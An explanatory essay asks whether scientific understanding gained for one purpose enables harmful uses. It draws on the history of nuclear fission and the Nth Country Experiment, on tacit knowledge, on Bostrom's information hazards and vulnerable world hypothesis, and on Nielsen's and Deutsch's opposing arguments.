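# Does understanding gained for one purpose enable other, harmful purposes?

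## What the question asks

In the 1930s physicists fired neutrons at uranium to learn how the atomic nucleus behaves, not to build a weapon. Their results made possible the bombs that the United States used to destroy two cities in 1945.

Understanding here means knowledge of how something works that people can write down and apply to more than one problem. People seek it for ends of their own, such as a cure or a source of power, and others can then apply it to ends the discoverers never wanted. Nuclear physics is the standard example, but some writers think this holds far beyond physics. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use" in *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on the dangers of artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If he is right, researchers' aims are a poor guide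 to what others will do with their results. But his sentence could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support the others.

### What a harmful use needs

Understanding does no damage by itself. A harmful use also needs tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey; materials and equipment; and a state, group or capable individual that intends the harm and can organise the work. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis lists what a nation needs, besides the will, to build a nuclear bomb. Little on the list is understanding in the strict sense. It includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, chemists, electronics specialists, money, a test site and institutions able to run a very large construction project.

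One experiment came close to isolating the understanding. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, an American centre of bomb design, started the Nth Country Experiment to see whether a few capable physicists from outside the field could design a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists had recent doctorates, could use only unclassified literature, and communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that no one's facial expression could give them a hint. After about three person-years of work they had designed a plutonium bomb on paper, and a senior Livermore designer later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

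So good physicists could gain the understanding with access to a library. But the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory had excluded engineering and fabrication from the start, because it wanted to test design alone. Its staff estimated that producing the plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would have cost about $60 million at the time, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred employees. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a blog post on the experiment, adds that someone would still have to cast the explosives, shape the parts and assemble the device, and could be killed doing so.

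Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, defines this as knowledge that cannot be passed from one person to another by impersonal means such as documents and computer files. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb-making relies so heavily on such knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to do it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, people who wanted the weapons back would face something like inventing them again. The wartime physicists had underestimated this reliance. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because the design task would be too easy; the laboratory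 ended up needing several thousand staff.

Livermore's early history supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than people sometimes suggest. Dennis reports that its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two test devices fizzled. They were also trying novel materials and techniques, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Dennis estimates that a programme without tacit knowledge generally fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but does not necessarily stop.

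Equipment can also replace skill. When the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, was new, a laboratory depended on the one technician with the manual skill to do it. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to run it. An obstacle to misuse in one decade may therefore be gone in the next, even if no one's understanding has changed.

The actor matters as much as the other factors, and actors who intend harm often lack something else they need to cause it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya's government a complete weapons production system, but Dennis doubts anyone in Libya could have used it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got further. By Nielsen's account, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far short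 of the apocalypse its leaders were working for.

### Dual-use, information hazard and uplift

*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) describes two common definitions of "dual-use". European and American export rules apply the term to items with both civil and military uses. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences applied it to technologies that people can use legitimately for human betterment and misuse for bioterrorism. Military uses aren't always harmful, as with a vaccine for soldiers, and people can do harm without military technology, as with poisoning. A question about good and harmful purposes therefore needs the broader sense, usable for both benefit and harm. The gas centrifuge meets both definitions because it can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

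Taken that broadly, the word covers most of biology, and officials have wanted a narrower class to regulate. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* describes such research as legitimate life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply to cause significant harm. In one example from the 2000s, researchers accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The accident exposes a weakness in the definition, which depends on what people can expect. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) also acknowledges that many researchers may not recognise when their work has this potential. The term no longer has an official role in the United States, where the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced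 the earlier rules in July with rules on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *Information Hazards* (2011) and distinguished several forms of it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the details themselves help an attacker. The mere idea of using fission in a bomb was an idea hazard, because a well-prepared developer could work out the details alone. A demonstration that something is possible can also help. The Livermore physicists listed knowing from the outset that a bomb could be built among their advantages over wartime Los Alamos. The paper catalogues ways in which information can do harm, but explicitly leaves open how common or serious those harms are and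 how they compare with the benefits.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a given source of help than without it. A manual gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same instructions just as quickly in a library. In 1982, according to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis judges that the gift barely changed how fast Pakistan developed its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. If so, the uplift in speed was small, even though few documents look more dangerous than blueprints for a bomb.

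### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that understanding gained for one purpose enables other, harmful purposes may be making any of three claims. The possibility claim is that the same understanding can also serve a harmful purpose. The likelihood claim is that gaining it makes harmful use more likely in practice. The balance claim is that the harm outweighs the good.

A little notation shows how they fit together. Let U be the understanding and H the harmful use. The possibility claim requires only that some route leads from U to H. The likelihood claim compares two probabilities, that of the harmful use when people have the understanding and that of the same use when they do not:

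P(H | U) > P(H | no U)

For the balance claim one has to multiply the difference between them by the size of the harm and set the result against the benefit:

[P(H | U) − P(H | no U)] × harm > benefit

For any understanding that does some good, the balance claim therefore implies the likelihood claim, which implies the possibility claim, but neither implication holds in reverse. The inequality also explains why a tiny rise in probability can convince some people of the balance claim. If the harm is the end of civilisation, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, almost any rise is enough to outweigh the good.

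The case of David Dobson, one of the Livermore physicists, shows only that understanding gained for one purpose can enable a harmful one, not that it makes harm more likely. Dobson had learned physics for ordinary scientific reasons and, with two colleagues, used it to produce a credible bomb design. But he had no plutonium, no factory and no wish to bomb anyone, and he left to teach physics at Beloit College in Wisconsin. As far as anyone can tell, what he had learned did not raise the chance of a nuclear explosion. No harm came of the design, and the government learned from it that a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The example covers Dobson's training and the design, but not all the open literature the team had read. Robert Selden, a colleague on the design, later thought a terrorist group could make a bomb if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources.

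Most real disputes are harder to settle. Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, describes one about enriching uranium with lasers. GE Hitachi, a nuclear company, applied in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial plant. The benefit to the company was clear, since it would make considerable profits if lasers proved cheaper than centrifuges. Nobody doubted that a way of enriching uranium might serve a weapons programme, but it was an open question whether technical limits would stop this one short of bomb-grade material. Acton calls the risks extremely hard to evaluate, mostly because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. A profitable plant might inspire other governments to copy it, but refusing the licence might lead the Australian firm that had developed the process to take it to another country. The likelihood claim is about the difference between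 those two futures, which nobody can work out by inspecting the laser alone.

The American policy of July 2026 separates these claims in its definitions. An experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, and the policy excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". A footnote then requires people to weigh the research's value for medical countermeasures against its potential harm, which is a judgement of balance. Microbiologists have objected over this balance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, as warning that the prohibited categories are broad and that shutting them down would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. The ASM's strategy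 officer, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead. Someone can hold that view and still agree that the research is dual-use.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical argument can support the possibility claim, and sometimes a stronger version of it. Nielsen argues that nobody could have had the benefits of quantum mechanics without the knowledge that also led to nuclear weapons. If such an argument is sound, it applies to discoveries that nobody has made yet, which no other kind of evidence does directly. But it can't show how often anyone will take the harmful route, because that depends on facts about skill, materials and intent at a given time.

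Case histories can show in detail how understanding led to a harmful use, including who knew what, which ingredient was missing and how someone supplied it. A single well-documented case proves that such a use can happen, but cases are poor evidence of how often it does, and their causes can be disputed. Dennis suggests that India used some knowledge from its civilian nuclear programme in its weapons programme, but notes that George Perkovich and other scholars believe the Indian researchers wanted a bomb from the beginning. On their reading, the intent came before the understanding and may explain why India sought it.

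Statistical studies can compare many countries, fields or discoveries, including those where nothing bad happened, to estimate how much more often harm follows when the understanding is present. As in the Indian dispute, the main difficulty is that the governments that seek civilian technology may be the ones that already want weapons. In that case, civilian technology and weapons will appear together in the data even if the technology adds nothing. Researchers can adjust only for motives they can measure, and governments have good reasons to hide theirs.

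A trial controls for motive by randomly assigning people to work with or without some source of help. The difference between the two groups' results directly measures uplift. Trials are less realistic, however, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon and have to set a harmless task that resembles part of the work. The Nth Country Experiment resembled a trial but had no comparison group, and its participants ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. It showed that physicists of that quality could produce a weapon design from open sources, but not how much any particular source had helped them or what weaker physicists would have done.

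Researchers can study real users with real intentions by observing systems in use, for example through records of what people ask AI models to do. This can show that people attempt misuse and what form their attempts take. But researchers see only detected attempts, and they rarely know what the same person would have managed without the system.

Case histories are especially prone to selection on the outcome, the error of studying only the cases in which harm followed. Every nuclear arsenal relied on nuclear physics, so P(U | H), the probability that the understanding was present given that the harm occurred, is close to 1. The likelihood claim concerns P(H | U), the probability that the harm occurs given that the understanding is present, which may be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries master the physics and 9 of them build bombs. Then P(U | H) is 9 out of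 9, while P(H | U) is 9 out of 100. A historian who studies only those 9 countries cannot work out the second figure.

Such a sample leaves out many countries. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 2025, Nielsen wrote that there were still fewer than ten. Including the missing countries gives a more accurate rate, but one that may not apply to other fields. Acton judges that controls on dual-use nuclear technology had been remarkably successful up to 2016. To the extent that this is right, the low number of nuclear powers is partly a result of inspections, treaties and export rules, and would be a poor guide to a field of knowledge that has none of them.

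## The argument that deep understanding serves any purpose

Nielsen's claim covers every field of knowledge, and its wording has changed. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that there is a sense in which human understanding is "always dual use", because it makes the universe more malleable to people's will in a very general way. By April 2025 he had dropped the hedge and replaced "always" with "intrinsically". In *Which Future?*, the text of a talk, Nielsen (2026) wrote of "a deep enough understanding", a qualification that makes the thesis easier to defend and harder to test.

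*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs".

Nielsen doesn't set the argument out in steps. A reconstruction from his essays runs roughly like this:

1. The better people understand how some part of the world works, the more control they gain over it.
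2. Nothing in the understanding itself limits that control to good ends.
3. The control that people need for the benefits is very often the control that others would need to cause harm.
4. Therefore a deep enough understanding can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones, and people cannot have the benefits without also creating means of harm.

Premise 1 has exceptions. Astronomers understand a good deal about how stars shine but cannot dim one. Even this exception is only partial, because stars shine by fusing light nuclei, and people who understood fusion built thermonuclear bombs. Nielsen illustrates premise 2 with an example from virology, the protease cleavage site, which is a place where an enzyme cuts a protein. He sees nothing good or bad in knowing what makes such a site efficient. The argument depends most on premise 3, which he supports in two different ways.

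### The dial and the stream

Suppose researchers want a virus to carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells. The virus has to get past the immune system without spreading too far or killing the patient, so the researchers have to learn what controls immune evasion, spread and lethality. Nielsen argues that when people learn to control a system to improve outcomes, they can very often use the same control to make outcomes worse, just as a dial can be turned both ways.

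Let y be something that matters, such as lethality, and x something a researcher can change. If y = f(x), anyone who knows f can choose x to make y small or large.

The dial argument has limits even in biology. Researchers usually learn f only over the range they study. A therapy team studies the safe end, so its results may be a poor guide to the dangerous end. Sometimes causing harm was also already easy. A surgeon who learns to repair a heart valve learns very little about stopping a heart beyond what other people already knew, so that understanding can be used for harm but gives almost no uplift.

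Nielsen concedes a larger exception in a footnote to the 2026 essay, where he calls the dial argument a heuristic and says that it doesn't directly apply to nuclear weapons. A bomb depends on a qualitative change, the supercritical chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits causes more than one other to split, on average, so the number of splitting nuclei grows exponentially. Turning up a milder effect doesn't produce this change. Quantum mechanics and the bomb are Nielsen's main historical example, so the concession means that this example can support only his other argument.

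That argument concerns how far upstream the understanding lies. Deeper understanding expands people's control of matter in general, Nielsen writes, and the deeper it is, the more it lies upstream of all applications, good and bad. He gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the reasoning works. Suppose that each application of a discovery has a 1 per cent chance of being seriously harmful, independently of the others. With n applications, the chance that at least one is seriously harmful is

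1 − 0.99ⁿ

By this calculation, a narrow discovery with 10 applications has about a 10 per cent chance of leading to at least one that is seriously harmful, while a fundamental discovery with 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. The same calculation would apply to seriously protective applications, so it does not establish whether the good outweighs the bad.

Nielsen agrees that this is a separate matter and does not derive the balance claim from his thesis. He sees no reason to assume in advance that greater control will tend towards good or bad ends. He thinks that whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm is an empirical question about the structure of reality, and that progress so far suggests only that the two are thoroughly intermixed.

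The dial argument would also be more useful than the upstream argument to someone trying to prevent harm. It identifies a particular danger, the reverse of the benefit researchers are after, which a reviewer could look for before the work begins. The upstream argument doesn't indicate what the danger will be. In the Future of Life Institute's June 2025 podcast *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?*, Nielsen doubted that the people working on the discovery of the neutron were thinking about the incineration of Hiroshima, which was only 13 years away.

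### Why explanations reach beyond their first problem

The physicist David Deutsch's account of knowledge helps explain why one piece of understanding would lead to many applications. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) uses "reach" to mean the ability of some explanations to solve problems beyond those they were created to solve. A reader's review of the book quotes his example, the theory that the Earth's axis is tilted. People proposed it to explain why the sun's height in the sky changes over the year. With a little knowledge of heat and spinning bodies, it also explains the seasons. The theory also implies, whether or not anyone had asked about that, that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, because a tilt that leans the north towards the sun leans the south away from it.

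Deutsch ties this to what makes an explanation good. In his interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he says a good explanation is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. Changing the tilt theory so that it accounts for summer in Europe but has no consequences for Australia would ruin it. If that is right, discoverers can't choose the reach of what they discover. This strongly supports premise 2, since a theory of the nucleus that held inside power stations but failed inside bombs would be a worse theory of power stations too.

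Reach gives weaker support to premise 3, because it concerns what an explanation explains, and explaining something is not yet controlling it. The tilt theory has enormous reach, but the worst anyone can easily do with it is plan an invasion around the winter. Deutsch also doesn't draw a moral like Nielsen's from reach. Berry's (2011) review of the book for Times Higher Education, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls the book profoundly optimistic and traces the optimism to Deutsch's confidence in people's "constructive inventiveness".

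### An urn that may hold a black ball

Nielsen's thesis leaves open how harmful the uses might be. Bostrom addressed that question in 2019 by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

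The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one. More exactly, Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, supposes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
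- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

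As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that they could easily set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Other scientists would have worked out the method, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and they could hardly have confiscated all the glass and batteries. A real bomb is hard to build because of the plutonium or enriched uranium it needs, not the energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that a kiloton's worth of electricity would cost about $50,000.

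A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still count as a vulnerability. The expected number of attacks is roughly the number of people able to carry one out times the fraction willing to. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small nuclear device. That might not devastate civilisation, because most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

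Some vulnerabilities in his typology do not require a malicious actor. Technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to do something slightly damaging, such as emitting greenhouse gases. It might also cause devastation by accident. American scientists expected their 1954 thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Accidental harm lies outside a question about purposes, but here the danger came from too little understanding, and more would have made the test safer.

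Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't follow from Nielsen's thesis, because all deep understanding might have harmful uses that societies can cope with. Nor does it depend on that thesis, since someone without much understanding might discover a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

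Nielsen's own version is the recipe for ruin, which is narrower than a black ball because it has to be cheap and easy. He asks people to imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe with which a bright teenager, given $10,000 and a month, could build a device that destroys the world. In 2026 he called it "very likely" that such recipes exist. He admits that his evidence is mostly analogy and intuition, and he finds that people's intuitions depend heavily on their training. He thinks physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists mostly haven't.

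One reassuring argument is that if a recipe for ruin were easy to find, one would have turned up by now. People apply this argument to ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Water molecules in the oceans have been rearranging for billions of years without forming it. Nielsen replies that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas someone who understood water deeply would know where to look. This reply removes one reason for thinking that recipes for ruin are impossible, but it gives no reason to think that any exist.

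### From "can serve" to "will serve"

The four numbered steps include no premises about anyone's intentions, skill or supplies, so at best they establish the possibility claim. Nielsen sometimes claims more. His statement that people can very often turn a control the other way is about ability. His 2023 forecast that superintelligence, by speeding up understanding, would lead to "many destructive things, no matter how good the guardrails" needs premises about people.

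Nielsen answers the objection that nobody wants the end of the world by arguing that groups seeking an apocalypse have been more common than one might assume, though fortunately most were not very competent. He cites the historian Charles Townshend's statement that police found enough sarin at Aum Shinrikyo's premises to kill over four million people. He adds that the desire to dominate others is far more widespread than the desire to destroy everything, and that competition for power can push states towards very dangerous capabilities.

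This deals with motive fairly well. However, Aum Shinrikyo is an awkward example for the rest of the forecast, because even with that much poison, if Townshend is right, the cult came nowhere near killing millions. Causing mass death required something more than understanding. Nielsen worries that AI would supply it by giving such groups the competence they have lacked. This worry is also why he thinks that making individual AI models safe does not address the main danger.

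Nielsen concedes more about materials. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark, which prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, and he names fissile material as the bottleneck. So in the field he cites most often, the scarcity of one material may have kept people who could design such a bomb from building it for decades.

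### Whether "deep enough" leaves anything to test

If someone points to understanding that has never had a harmful use, a defender of the thesis can answer that it wasn't deep enough, or that the harmful use hasn't turned up yet. The second answer has some merit. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Nielsen says that people could have invented public-key cryptography hundreds of years ago, because the ideas were hidden in number theory all that time. But if both answers are always available, no observation could count against the thesis.

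The claim that every deep understanding has some harmful use is hard to prove or refute, partly because it combines a claim about all cases with a claim that something exists. Finding harmful uses in ten fields doesn't prove it, since an eleventh may have none. If people find none in the eleventh, the claim could still be true, because they may not have looked long enough.

Nielsen told the interviewer that he was to some extent describing an empirical fact, a pattern across millennia, and gave the use of Newtonian mechanics in artillery calculations as another example. "I can't prove that this is always the case", he said. He goes further with the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he says isn't testable in the usual sense because it concerns all possible future technologies, though knowledge of things like fire and pandemics can make it more or less plausible.

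The thesis would become testable if someone defined its terms beforehand. Deutsch's notion of reach suggests measuring an explanation's depth by how many unrelated problems it had solved by a given date. The test would also need a time limit and a threshold for harm, since without a threshold even planning an invasion around the winter would count. Someone could then list discoveries without regard to their consequences and check whether those with greater reach led to serious harm more often. A weak or absent relation would count against the thesis. Nielsen's examples can't be used for this test because he chose them knowing their consequences.

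This would remove "intrinsically" from the thesis and make it a claim about a tendency. The evidence could probably support only that weaker claim anyway, and a tendency would be enough to matter for policy.

### Whether understanding helps defenders as much

Deutsch rejects the urn analogy. He told Walker that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge can protect people from dangers they don't yet know about. He thinks they should draw faster. He says that every earlier civilisation fell, and that a little more knowledge, of hygiene or irrigation for example, would have saved them. None, he says, fell because it had created too much scientific knowledge. He also argues that a large number of people could work on countermeasures against the few who might try to destroy civilisation, though he concedes that too few currently do.

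He seems partly right about the urn, because whether an invention devastates a society depends on what else that society has. Bostrom accepts this too, and writes of vulnerabilities that open and later close when protection becomes affordable. They disagree about whether protection will arrive in time.

The historical record is less one-sided than Deutsch makes it. Bostrom agrees that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, but he points out that European advances in ocean travel and military power could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Deutsch could fairly reply that these peoples suffered from having too little knowledge. But they suffered because other people had more, so the total amount of understanding in the world is the wrong measure. Nielsen also raises a selection problem, which is that people who had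 lived in a much less friendly world would not be around to remark on how well things had gone.

Nielsen's main reply is that attack and defence need not be symmetrical. One person can start a fire for free. By the estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 per cent of national output. Such defence involves building codes, materials and institutions, and he argues that it moves only as fast as institutions change, while discovery can move much faster. He also imagines "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies people had.

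But he concedes much to the other side. For every asbestos or leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. His 2024 essay describes an alternative view in which safety improves as fast as power grows, and he notes that violence between people has gradually fallen over the same four centuries in which science did most to increase what an individual can do. That decline is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which understanding favours attackers.

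Neither man's general argument settles the matter, and probably no general argument could, because the balance between offence and defence presumably differs from field to field. Fire is easy to start and hard to guard against everywhere at once, but a good vaccine can protect people against many separate releases of the same pathogen. The balance may also change within a field as protective measures catch up.

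### Two models of what understanding adds

Even where no defence exists, the effect of better understanding depends on how it combines with the other things an attacker needs. Consider a group that already wants to cause some particular harm. The figures that follow are invented. The group has a 0.5 chance of gaining the understanding, a 0.1 chance of gaining the skill once it has the understanding, and a 0.02 chance of obtaining the materials once it has both. If it needs all three, the chance of success is their product:

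0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001

If someone then publishes everything the group needed to understand, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the chance of success doubles to 0.002. If the group also finds good teachers and its chance of gaining the skill rises to 0.5, the chance of success becomes 0.01, ten times the starting figure. Because the model multiplies the chances, improving any one of them raises the chance of success by the same factor however low the others are. The absolute gain does depend on the others. Full understanding alone adds only 0.001 here, but would add 0.025 if the chance of obtaining materials were 0.5.

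In the rival model, the same figures stand for the share of each requirement that the group can meet, and the smallest share determines how much progress it makes. Similarly, a baker with enough flour for fifty loaves but enough yeast for two can bake only two, and more flour would not help.

| Invented case | Multiplying model | Scarcest-ingredient model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding 0.5, skill 0.1, materials 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
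| Understanding raised to 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Skill raised to 0.5 as well | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The columns measure different things, so only the changes down each column are comparable. In the scarcest-ingredient model, neither publishing the understanding nor teaching the skill does harm as long as materials remain the tightest constraint.

The history of homemade bomb designs hardly helps to decide between the scarcest-ingredient model and the multiplying model, because under either one we would expect decades without a homemade bomb, even after designs had appeared. If 100 groups had each faced the odds in the multiplying model, the chance that none of them succeeded would be about 90 per cent before publication and about 82 per cent after it.

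Tasks at which people succeed fairly often, such as harmless stand-ins for single steps of the work, would provide more informative evidence. Researchers could vary understanding and supplies separately by giving some people instructions, some better equipment, some both and some neither. If instructions improved the success rate by a similar factor with poor equipment and with good, that would favour the multiplying model. If they helped the well equipped a lot and the badly equipped not at all, that would favour the scarcest-ingredient model. Outside the laboratory, a gradual rise in misuse as knowledge spread, with supplies unchanged, would support the multiplying model. If misuse stayed flat while knowledge spread and then jumped when some material became easy to buy, that would support the scarcest-ingredient model.

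Both calculations assume that better understanding does not change the supply of anything else, which may be their weakest point. Nielsen separates intellectual barriers to discovery from barriers of resources and experiment, and notes that intelligence can sometimes substitute for resources. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson still had to build a huge accelerator, but they also designed better detectors, which no doubt reduced the cost. Similarly, understanding how to enrich uranium with lasers might make enriched uranium less scarce.

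Bostrom's easy bomb is the extreme case, a discovery that removes the need for the scarce material. If the figure for materials rises from 0.02 to 1 and nothing else changes, the chance in the multiplying model rises fiftyfold, to 0.05. In the scarcest-ingredient model it rises from 0.02 to 0.1, where skill becomes the limit. So even if only the scarcest ingredient counts, understanding how to do without it can be very dangerous.

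## Historical cases: nuclear fission and its comparisons

The bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The physicists involved left letters, patents and secret reports. Historians can use these to work out what understanding fission made possible at each step and what people still had to build.

### Before fission

In the early 1930s, most nuclear physicists wanted to know what the nucleus was made of and how it behaved. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found plenty of early speculation about atomic energy but concluded that scientists weren't pursuing it as a goal. Baracca (2012), in *The Global Diffusion of Nuclear Technology*, writes that putting this energy to practical use was one of the field's basic goals from the beginning. The work he cites for this dates from 1939, when physicists already knew of fission, so it is weak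 evidence about earlier motives. His better evidence is that Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, won over donors and companies by pointing to possible applications. Physicists' purposes were probably mixed, at least where the machines were expensive.

Some people had also seen a danger long before. The chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth in 1903 as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and Pierre Curie warned in his 1905 Nobel lecture that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands. Yet in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". He had good reason, because when two of his colleagues split lithium nuclei with fast protons the year before, so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the splitting released.

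Another colleague, James Chadwick, had meanwhile identified the neutron, which has no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. The neutron gave physicists a better probe, but they still knew of no self-sustaining reaction.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to England from Nazi persecution, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each reaction could cause two more. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard then patented the idea, which was the only way he had to control what others did with it, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

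But Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way, and the reactions he described in most detail could not have sustained a chain reaction. Leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable and suspected him of wanting to make money from it. Their doubts about the physics were reasonable, though he turned out to be right about the danger. Szilard recounts in *The Intellectual Migration* that he gave up the patent in December 1938 and reinstated it early in 1939.

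### Fission and the appeal for silence

He changed his mind because of a result from Berlin. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought some of the products were elements heavier than uranium. At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that they could not separate one of the products of this reaction from barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium.

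In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained how a uranium nucleus could split. They treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid. In a nucleus as heavy as uranium's, the electric charge nearly cancels the surface tension that holds the drop together, so the energy from one captured neutron may be enough to split it in two. If one fragment is barium, with 56 of uranium's 92 protons, the other should have 36, which makes it krypton. They calculated that the fragments would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times the energy a carbon atom releases when it burns.

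Physicists had been splitting uranium for more than four years without knowing it. During that time nobody could use fission for power or bombs, which is fairly direct evidence that understanding it was necessary. But knowing that uranium split wasn't enough to produce a chain reaction. Physicists also had to find out whether fission released free neutrons, and how many. Meitner and Frisch expected the fragments to lose their surplus neutrons through radioactive decay, which turns neutrons into protons, and wrote nothing about the release of free neutrons.

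By then Szilard was in New York, where he urged Fermi, now at Columbia University, to keep any such result secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris that Szilard correctly guessed was working on the same problem. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he presented the letter as only a precaution, to explain a cable that might follow. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding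 that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the papers, and on 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to help, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

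Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported a Washington experiment on neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that the neutrons in that experiment were a harmless side effect. The French decided to publish anyway.

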